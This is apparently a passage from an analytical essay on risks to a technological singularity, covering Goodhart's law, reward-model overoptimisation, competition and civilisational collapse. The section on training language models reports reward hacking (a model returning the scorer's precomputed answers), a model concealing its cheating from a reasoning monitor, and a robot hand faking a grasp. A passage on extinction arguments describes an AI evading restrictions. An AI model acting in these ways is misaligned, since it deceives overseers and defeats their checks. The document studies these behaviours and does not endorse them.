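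The five-step argument needs more than this. It rests on the claim that a singularity is a path of ever stronger optimisation, which is true of AI research if an intelligence explosion happens. But making machines better at designing machines doesn't by itself reduce the number of spare parts a power station keeps. Somebody would have to use the new ability to make everything else leaner.

They could also use it to make everything else safer. Capable AI could test a power grid against millions of imagined failures, including many that no engineer would think of, and design cheap reserves for the worst of them. It could also watch for early signs of trouble, since many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach instability. Engineers have shown with drones that a monitor can detect this without a detailed model of the machine. AI could also make repairs quickly. Marković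 and Gros note that an optimised system can stay close to its best state in a changing environment if it keeps adapting and the changes are slow enough. A singularity would bring very fast change, but it might bring faster adaptation too. Software could adapt within minutes, although a new dam or transformer would still take years to build.

All this depends on AI being reliable enough to trust with the repairs. The Go studies give reason to doubt that it is, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 adds to the doubt. It depends at least as much on what people do with the gains. Suppose AI maintenance cuts the railway's average new delay from 5 minutes to 2.5, which lowers the critical buffer from 13.4 minutes to 6.7. If managers keep their 14 minutes of spare time, the railway becomes much safer than before. If a competitor forces them to cut the buffer to 7 minutes and run more trains,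 ordinary days still go as smoothly as before. But if a storm or a failure of the AI system then pushes new delays back to 5 minutes, which the old 14-minute buffer could handle, the average delay grows by 6.4 minutes at every connection.

Competition would probably push many companies, and perhaps countries, towards the leaner choice, since they would get the benefits immediately while everyone would share the risk. The world already depends on a few firms for advanced chips, largely because concentrating production has been cheaper than duplicating it. Regulators can require buffers, as they do for banks, but they have usually done so after a breakdown. That has worked tolerably well for banks and railways because societies survived each breakdown and had years to learn from it, but they might not have that much time during a singularity.

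## What goes wrong when the wrong thing is optimised

A system with ample reserves can still do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal well. People rarely state everything they care about. Nothing in the stated goal makes an optimiser protect what they leave out, and a stronger optimiser finds more ways to sacrifice it for a better score. A singularity could therefore go badly without any breakdown, because the machines were so good at doing what people had asked for.

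### Good for the department, bad for the firm

Operations researchers were already worried about a small version of this problem in the early 1950s. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible measure of success, and warned that calculating with the wrong measure means answering the wrong question. McKean (1953) developed the point in an address, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, with examples such as a sales department that tries to get the most sales per dollar of selling expense.

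Suppose the department can either visit only its best customers, spending $1,000 to sell $20,000 of goods, or visit every customer, spending $5,000 to sell $60,000. The first plan brings in $20 per dollar spent and the second only $12, so the department prefers the first. But if the firm earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before selling costs, the first plan makes a profit of $5,000 and the second $13,000, so the more efficient plan earns the firm $8,000 less.

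McKean used "sub-optimization" for any decision made below the top level, a more neutral sense than most later writers gave it. He thought such decisions were unavoidable, because no manager can compare every possible use of every dollar, and harmful only when a department's measure conflicts with the aims of the whole organisation. Charging departments for what they use can sometimes align the two. Soldiers who buy their clothing out of an allowance will take care of it, as the army wants. But if they also had to buy their rifles and grenades out of that allowance, they might economise in ways the army doesn't want.

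### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version is: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. A basketball coach who picks players by height, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), could encounter all four.

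- Regressional: the measure matches the goal only loosely. Tall applicants play better on average, but the tallest will usually be less good than their height suggests.
- Extremal: the relationship changes at extreme values. Some of the tallest people alive have growth disorders that make it hard for them to run.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Thicker soles make every player taller and none of them better.
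- Adversarial: other people game the measure. Applicants who know the rule stand on tiptoe.

McKean told a joke that fits the extremal kind. A motorcycle policeman was closing in on a driver who had modified his car to do 120 miles an hour. When the driver accelerated away, the policeman concluded that his own motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his own speed by how fast the gap was changing, which had worked well enough with slower cars.

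Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the measure, which makes them especially important for AI. Suppose, for example, that a school teaches 30 hours a week and inspectors look only at the subjects that have tests. Children need the other subjects too, so let the value of their week be the tested hours multiplied by the untested ones. With 10 tested hours, the value is 10 × 20 = 200. Raising the tested hours to 15 increases it to 225, but it falls back to 200 at 20 hours and to 125 at 25. A head teacher who moves a few hours to tested subjects therefore improves the school, but one who moves all of them gets the best test results and reduces the value of the children's week to zero.

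This result assumes that tested and untested lessons compete for the same hours, and that neither can make up for a complete lack of the other. If the value were the sum of the hours instead of the product, moving lessons around would do no harm. An incomplete objective is therefore most dangerous when the things it omits are hard to replace and use resources that would advance the objective if used elsewhere. Human survival would meet both conditions if machines could advance their objectives with the land and energy that people live on.

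### The optimiser's curse

Picking the best-looking of many options can also lead to disappointment when the measure is right on average. Suppose that every option is truly worth 0, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options will appear to be worth about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, because a larger search is likely to include a larger error in an option's favour. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The choice itself does no harm here, since every option is equally good, but plans that rely on getting 3.2 will fail.

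When the options really do differ, searching harder usually pays. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which both the true worth X and the error Z follow a bell curve. If the errors average zero, it is

expected worth = average worth + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the options vary as much as the errors do, half of any apparent advantage is real. The winner of a larger search is then better than the winner of a smaller one, even though it also falls further short of its score. A planner can correct for this by discounting high scores.

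Rare but enormous errors are much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that bell-curve errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large differences in true worth, a higher score goes with a lower true worth among the top-scoring options. Suppose, for example, that all measurements are exact except one in a thousand, when the instrument malfunctions and shows a huge number unrelated to the option. The table compares this case with the other two. In its last two columns, true worth has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

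| Options compared | Apparent worth of the winner if all are worth 0 | True worth of the winner with bell-curve errors | True worth of the winner with rare malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0 |

When the measure can malfunction, a search through a hundred options does well, but a search through 10,000 almost always picks an option whose high score is a malfunction. Even then, the winner is on average no worse than an option picked at random. Errors unrelated to the options can therefore waste all of an optimiser's effort. Optimisation does worse than chance only if the errors favour harmful options, as they do when the inspectors' measure rewards the school for cutting everything else.

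### Training a language model too hard

AI companies face this problem when they train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people like, so at some point answers with higher scores may no longer be better.

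Gao and colleagues wanted to find that point. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead. They used it to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller reward models and scored those answers with the large one.

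They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Either way, the scores from the large reward model rose at first and then fell, while those from the small one kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the large model's score was

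R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the model would normally give, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain is greatest when d is α/2β and disappears when d is twice that. Because d grows very slowly with the number of answers, a gain that peaked at 32 answers would not disappear until about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve merely fitted to existing results.

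Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, held up better under optimisation. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. One with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a flawed measure more, although the comparison covers only two sizes.

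Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They saw no sign of the adversarial kind, which they thought their models were too weak to produce, and they warned that their curves might not apply to models that could. Their experiment also leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want.

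By 2025 models were exploiting their scoring much more directly, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR described how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that instead of computing its own. The model cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of AI research tasks but in under 1 per cent at a broader set of software tasks, apparently because it could see how the scoring worked in the first set. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted behaviour like this, it answered no ten times out of ten, so an AI can describe people's wishes correctly and still not act on them.

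Penalising a model for signs of cheating can create a new measure to game. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

### Whether any goal, pursued to the extreme, would kill everyone

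The most extreme version of the argument is that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if something pursued it far enough. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call this the weak version of extinction-level Goodhart's law. They take no position on whether it is true, but set out a typical argument for it:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms.
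2. Unless something prevents it, a misspecified goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Taken to the extreme, this disruption would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. People would probably also resist, which would give the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
4. Restrictions on what the AI may do would fail if it were powerful enough.

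Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without that order, or damage its own camera so that it can't see the line. It might also find a method nobody had thought of.

The first premise seems right, but the second is much harder to establish because it has to hold for almost every imperfect goal. A goal could be badly wrong about happiness and still be accurate enough about keeping people alive. An AI might also have a goal that it can achieve completely with modest resources, although it could keep acquiring more to make sure it had succeeded. The argument concerns the limit of extreme optimisation, and Kovarik and colleagues make no claim about how much optimisation it would take or whether any real machine could do that much. A person could therefore accept all four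 premises and still think that AI poses little danger in practice.

The hypothesis is unusually hard to test. A direct experiment would require an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if the hypothesis were true. The alternative is a mathematical model, but a useful one would need many features of the real world. The AI would have to be able to take its surroundings apart and get round restrictions, some outcomes would have to represent extinction, and the model couldn't reduce improving human wellbeing to a single ready-made action. Kovarik and colleagues compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stays still can't settle that dispute, however precise it is. Each added feature makes a model harder to solve, so they suggest that current scientific methods could be unable to detect a danger of this kind, if it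 exists.

That doesn't make the danger more likely, but it does mean that neither the lack of a convincing demonstration nor the lack of a refutation should change anybody's mind much. Researchers can still study the premises separately. The experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, supports the idea that optimising hard for an imperfect measure can undo earlier gains, but it involved no resources to seize or restrictions to evade. Whether people are likely to lose control of AI in practice also depends on how companies build and deploy it.

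### Competition as an optimiser

Optimisation doesn't require anybody to choose an objective. Markets favour firms that make profits, and wars favour countries that fight well, whether or not this is good for humanity. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay posted online in 2026, argues that competition of this sort pushes every civilisation towards extinction, and that the problem would exist even if nobody had ever thought of AI.

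The essay imagines that the sea monster Cthulhu will wake up in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend an affordable amount on stopping him. Everyone accepts the evidence, but the author still expects humanity to fail, because any country that pays for the defence falls behind countries that spend the money on growth or weapons. Competition would reward preparation only if disasters were frequent and mild, like the infections the immune system fights. A disaster that happens once and kills everyone gives prudent countries no chance to outcompete reckless ones.

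How convincing this argument is depends on what the preparation costs. If it lowers a country's growth from 3 per cent a year to 2.5, then after 200 years its economy will be only 38 per cent as large as that of a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 3 per cent. But if the country gives up 1 per cent of its consumption each year, without cutting investment or its army, its economy need not fall behind. The argument therefore applies strongly to precautions that reduce growth or military power, as a pause in AI development might well do, but only weakly to cheap ones.

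The objection the author considers strongest is that almost any goal requires staying alive, so sufficiently intelligent people or machines should learn to protect the civilisation they depend on. The author accepts this in principle but thinks that those who act on it will lose to rivals who understand it equally well and leave the work to others. A commenter replied that this assumes nearly perfect competition with no planning, and pointed to the worldwide agreement to stop using CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The author conceded that the world could easily be more like that, but maintained that a few threats without early warning signs would be enough to cause extinction.

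In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His argument doesn't depend on anyone dying. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should farm.

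Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a defensive advantage so great that a society could safely ignore its competitors. If nothing else would work, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance gets at least 1 in 8. Getting the result down to 1 per cent takes about 78 per cent confidence in each of the three. That may sound modest, but it is hard to justify for the later ones, because a world that has failed to form a government or to cooperate is probably a world in which cooperation is difficult.

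A singularity could make this better or worse. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve very quickly under competition and lose any trait that didn't help them compete. But Assadi also notes that a singularity might give one country enough power to conquer the world, which would end the competition, and that AI systems could preserve a society's values much longer than mortal leaders can. Competition would then no longer determine the future, though most people still might not get to choose it. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad.

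The best evidence against both arguments is that people have sometimes stopped competing. Assadi recounts how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, dealt with overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, and drew lots for where each boat would start. Each day the boats moved one spot along, so everybody got a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

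The Alanya fishery and the CFC agreement refute the claim that competition always wins, but both had unusual advantages. A fisher who found another boat in his spot knew immediately that somebody had cheated, and had good reason to complain. With CFCs, the whole world faced the same damage, and the solution was fairly cheap. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to keep, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and much of the work happens on computers that outsiders can't see. Cooperation between governments isn't hopeless, but these two successes are weak evidence that it would work for AI.

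### What the remedies cost

One response to a flawed objective is to stop at "good enough", which economists call satisficing. In the table above, stopping at 100 options instead of 10,000 lowers the winner's true worth by about a third when the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors are rare malfunctions, it raises the true worth from 0 to 2.3. It is hard to know which case applies, because a malfunction looks exactly like a spectacular success. Setting a minimum score doesn't solve this, since malfunctions pass it easily. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving too far from its usual answers worked much like stopping early. The penalty gave no better answers at any given distance, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

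In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers. The designer supplies a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the quantiliser ranks them by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. The method relies on the observation in *Embedded Agency* that typical options avoid the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. If there are 10,000 options and 10 are malfunctions, the top 100 contain those 10 and 90 good ones. The quantiliser then gets an average true worth of about 2.4, compared with 0 for an optimiser that always takes the highest score and 3.9 for one with perfect measurements.

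A quantiliser also limits the expected harm. Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be in an ordinary random choice, so the expected harm can't rise more than 100-fold. But a 100-fold rise can still be too much. If one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, the quantiliser might cause one in every 10,000 choices, and an AI could easily make 10,000 choices in a day. A quantiliser also can't do anything outside the range of ordinary actions. That is a serious drawback for people who want a singularity, because they hope for cures and inventions far beyond what people would ordinarily produce.

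A better objective sacrifices less performance because the optimiser can keep working at full strength, but it requires more information about what people want. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, and above that level more data consistently helped. McKean's advice to count the effects on other departments is the same remedy applied to a firm. This remedy fails when everyone has overlooked something, since people often discover an omission only after an optimiser has exploited it. Discovering it late is tolerable if the damage is a bad sales plan that the firm can drop next year.

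The remaining option is for people to keep correcting the objective as they see the results. Gao and colleagues estimate what this could achieve in reinforcement learning if the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

According to this formula, four rounds let the model go four times as far before its answers start getting worse, and make its best score four times as high. The researchers warn that this can't continue for ever, and that the formula assumes each new reward model is as good as the last. Fresh feedback also doesn't correct the ordinary errors that cause the optimiser's curse.

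Kovarik and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which is that an AI that people constantly correct may in effect be maximising their approval. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people giving the feedback could have walked round to check, but checking gets harder as the work gets more complicated. It also takes time, and a company that waits for it may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

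## Catastrophes that could interrupt progress

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could stop AI research long before any machine was powerful enough to do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Many catastrophes would delay progress by years or decades while laboratories and factories recovered. In a worse one, people might lose most industrial technology and take centuries or millennia to rebuild it. The worst would end progress permanently, by killing everyone or leaving survivors unable to rebuild. Most of the evidence that catastrophes are likely concerns events that would cause only a delay, though some critics conclude that a singularity will never happen.

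How much a delay matters depends on what people are hoping for. By Bostrom's reasoning, starting to settle other stars fifty years late would lose almost nothing, but a 60-year-old who hopes that AI will cure ageing would probably die during a delay that long.

### The chance of an uninterrupted run

Let h be the chance each year of an event that interrupts progress. If h stays constant and one event doesn't make another more likely, the chance of getting through T years without any is

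exp(−hT)

where exp means "e to the power of". If h is 0.5 per cent, the chance is 97.5 per cent over 5 years, 86 per cent over 30 and 61 per cent over 100. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains how small risks add up by comparing nuclear war to flight delays. A traveller with a 1 in 100 chance of a long delay on any flight has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 flights.

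The argument from catastrophe is therefore weak if a singularity is close. An interruption has only a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving first if the singularity is five years away, compared with 39 per cent if it is a century away. This creates some tension within the case against the singularity, because the argument works best for people who already think that AI will improve slowly and carries little weight for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2030.

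Even the 39 per cent is mostly a chance of delay. If 90 of every 100 interrupting events cause a delay, 9 a long reversal and 1 a permanent end, the chance of at least one long reversal over a century is 4.4 per cent, and the chance of a permanent end is 0.5 per cent. Treating 39 per cent as the chance that humanity never reaches a singularity would then overstate it nearly 80-fold.

The yearly risk, h, is unlikely to stay constant. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported in its risk assessment for 2026 that the number of armed conflicts was the highest since the Second World War. A rising risk matters mainly over long timelines. If h starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every 20 years, the chance of no interruption is 97 per cent over 5 years, 77 per cent over 30 and about 1 per cent over 100.

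Disasters can also cluster, as when a war brings famine and disease. If the same number of disasters arrive in pairs, the chance of a century without a disaster rises from 61 to 78 per cent, because longer quiet periods separate the pairs. Clustering therefore makes interruptions rarer, but a larger share of them are long reversals, because two disasters at once are harder to recover from.

### Estimates for particular hazards

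The best recent estimates of the risk of nuclear war come from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) and its partners, who surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters twice. According to Open Nuclear Network, one of the partners, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.24 per cent a year for the experts and 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because the experts know the subject better but the superforecasters have better forecasting records. Those records come from questions that resolve much sooner and more often.

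A war between Russia and a member of the European Union could lead to such a catastrophe. Bormann (2025) surveyed 210 social scientists, whose median estimate of the probability of a high-intensity war of this kind was 15 per cent, far above the historical rate. The average was 26 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

Estimates for other hazards rely more on records of past events. *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (Marani and colleagues, 2021) analysed four centuries of outbreaks and put the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza at 0.3 to 1.9 per cent, depending on the period. Rougier and colleagues (2018) adjusted for eruptions missing from the geological record and estimated that a supervolcano erupts about once every 17,000 years, with a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000.

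The usual benchmark for solar storms is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs in Europe and North America. A similar storm today could damage power grids. Riley (2012) extrapolated from the strength of smaller storms and estimated a 12 per cent chance of another Carrington-scale storm within a decade. Moriña and colleagues (2019) modelled the time between storms and estimated a chance of between 0.46 and 1.88 per cent over the same period.

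| Event | At least one in 5 years (%) | In 30 years (%) | In 100 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war killing 10 million, experts | 1.2 | 7 | 22 |
| Nuclear war killing 10 million, superforecasters | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Pandemic as severe as 1918 | 1.5–9 | 9–43 | 26–85 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Carrington-sized storm, Riley | 6 | 32 | 72 |
| Carrington-sized storm, Moriña and colleagues | 0.2–0.9 | 1.4–6 | 5–17 |

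These figures hold only if each yearly rate stays constant. They also measure how often the events happen, not how often those events would stop AI research. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people without halting industrial progress, and OpenAI released GPT-3 during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

A rough value for h has to allow for this. Suppose the experts are right about nuclear war and such a war would interrupt AI research four times out of five. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and interrupts research one time in ten, a huge solar storm has a 0.2 per cent chance and interrupts it one time in five, and a supervolcanic eruption always interrupts it. Then h is about 0.34 per cent, or about 0.18 per cent with the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war. The fractions are guesses, but on these figures 0.5 per cent is somewhat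 high for these hazards. Engineered pathogens could raise the total, and the historical record of epidemics contains no useful information about them.

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered an older and broader set of forecasts in a 2022 tournament, which asked 169 forecasters about nuclear war and other threats. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 20 per cent. These figures include disasters caused by AI, so they don't estimate the risk from external hazards alone. They also predate most of the progress that has led people to expect advanced AI sooner.

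### Narrow points in AI's supply chain

A much smaller disaster could interrupt AI research by stopping a few factories. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and large electrical transformers can take years to arrive.

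The chip industry is vulnerable to disruption, but it has coped well with recent events, none of which stopped AI development. An earthquake in southern Taiwan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers, but its factories were soon running again. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but some carmakers had to cut production without them. Memory chips ran short from late 2025 into 2026 because manufacturers were moving capacity to AI. The shortage raised the price of phones and personal computers, since AI companies could pay more than other buyers.

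A war over Taiwan would do far more damage, whether or not the AI race had provoked it. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, a blockade that stopped all new supplies for three years would leave laboratories with an eighth of the computing power they had expected. This would set them back roughly three years, though they would keep most of their existing chips and could continue improving their algorithms. The delay would be longer if the war destroyed TSMC's factories and scattered its engineers, because a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build and longer to run well. Supply-chain concentration is therefore strong evidence that progress could be delayed, but almost none that it could end permanently.

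### Whether complexity itself is dangerous

Besides the external hazards considered so far, technological development itself might endanger civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anybody could have made them at home from common materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global authority can reliably stop governments, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use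 almost any weapon.

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that technologies that are beneficial or only moderately harmful, which Bostrom calls white and grey balls, could be enough to cause a collapse. New technologies build on old ones, so each depends on a growing number of others. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and when the servers fail, they fail for every farm that uses them.

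Manheim uses a simple model of this dependence. If a system needs all of its N components, and each fails independently with a probability F, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system needs every component to work, and each component fails in 1 per cent of years, the system fails in about 3 per cent of years with three components and 39 per cent with fifty. Giving each of the fifty an equally reliable backup reduces the figure to 0.5 per cent, but only if the backups fail independently, and Manheim points out that they are usually near copies of the original.

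Manheim builds on this to hypothesize that if technology keeps advancing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He lists three assumptions and says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false.

- At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps giving up resilience for efficiency.
- Growth never makes resources so abundant that resilience becomes easy to afford.
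- Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

A successful singularity might make the second and third assumptions false by producing the abundance that Altman expects and machines that are very good at finding faults. The hypothesis therefore applies better to the years before a singularity than to the world afterwards. But those years may be few, and a process that makes collapse almost certain if it continues indefinitely may make it only slightly more likely in the next thirty years.

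Manheim also gives three conditions under which an ordinary failure might become a collapse. People would have to be unable to go back to simpler systems, perhaps because they had scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it had retired. Failures would have to be rare enough for complexity to grow far beyond what anyone could repair or replace. Failures would also have to spread from system to system or share a cause. Partial precautions could increase the risk, because they prevent the small failures that would have revealed a weakness while it was still easy to fix.

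Manheim's evidence for hidden shared causes is good. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had closed. Research on other industries found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back. But a shortage of car paint is far less serious than the end of civilisation. Manheim shows how a collapse could happen and why firms, which wouldn't bear its full cost, would spend too little on preventing it, but he doesn't show that the pieces would all fail together.

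The two hypotheses imply different remedies. Better policing might stop someone from using a terrible weapon, but it wouldn't help much against fragility, which can cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm. Manheim would instead put more money into technologies that make systems resilient and look more closely at what other technologies might cause to fail.

### What past collapses suggest

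*Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) summarises the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's explanation of why societies collapse. Tainter defines a collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity, meaning its specialised jobs, social ranks and central control. He argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, soldiers and canals. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and still have to be paid for, until the society can no longer afford to respond to a shock it would once have survived.

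Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, puts more of the blame on inequality. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), he argues that hierarchies that extract wealth from the people at the bottom become fragile as extraction brings diminishing returns. He doesn't think collapse is inevitable today, and his remedies include smaller nuclear arsenals, lower carbon emissions and more democratic societies.

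On Tainter's account, AI could add another layer of complexity that takes many resources to maintain, or it could be the kind of innovation that lets a society solve problems with few resources again. On Kemp's, even AI that worked perfectly could weaken a society if a small group kept most of the gains. Neither account gives a probability of collapse for the modern world, because the number of past collapses is weak evidence about a civilisation with far more knowledge and far more dangerous weapons than its predecessors.

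Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, distinguishes crises that begin with an outside shock from those that a society produces itself, and notes that severe crises have historically been localised. When one society fell, others preserved useful knowledge and could trade with the survivors. If the whole world collapsed at once, no society would be left to do this, so recovery might be harder than it was after past collapses.

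### Whether people would recover

Societies have recovered from terrible losses. The video channel A Happier World describes several cases in its summary of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, yet it did little to slow Europe's technological and economic development, and the population recovered within about two centuries. In Hiroshima, water pumps and some trains were working within days of the atomic bomb, and the city regained its former population within a decade. Rome, by contrast, took about 1,400 years to regain its population after the fall of the western empire. Hiroshima's recovery is poor evidence about recovery from a global nuclear war, because the rest of Japan could send help.

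Luisa Rodriguez has made the most detailed attempt to estimate what would happen after a global collapse. Her *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers disasters of increasing severity.

- If half the world's people died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. Stored food would keep many survivors alive while they learned to farm, and between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.
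- If 90 per cent died and a nuclear winter followed, she still considers extinction very unlikely, because the 800 million survivors would include people in less affected regions.
- If 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people, she considers it fairly unlikely but is much less sure.

She expects extinction to become more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

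Her main reason is that many separate groups would all have to die out. If eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, the chance is 92 per cent, but that requires believing that a million people would almost certainly fail to keep even a small community going.

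The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If something such as a lingering engineered disease has a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are. She also collected discouraging cases, including the Franklin expedition, whose fit and well-supplied members died in the Arctic because they lacked the skills of the Inuit who lived there. Subsistence farmers who stayed on their own land would have a great advantage over explorers like these.

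People who survived a catastrophe might not rebuild civilisation. In a later post, Rodriguez considers whether they would if they had lost both industry and farming. She expects agriculture would begin again, because it began independently in several regions once the climate had stabilised. The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once, although it spread so quickly that nobody else had a chance to start one independently. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close.

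Rodriguez guesses that surviving tools and books would let people recover between 3 and 90 times as fast as humanity first developed. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She compares these times with an estimated natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year and gets a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery.

Those odds are too high to accept as they stand, because the calculation treats natural extinction as the only thing that could prevent recovery. People might also never industrialise again, or might use the weapons they rediscovered. Rodriguez warns that the post is a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, and that she now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mostly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. A Happier World adds that easily reached coal is disappearing, which would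 make a second industrial revolution harder.

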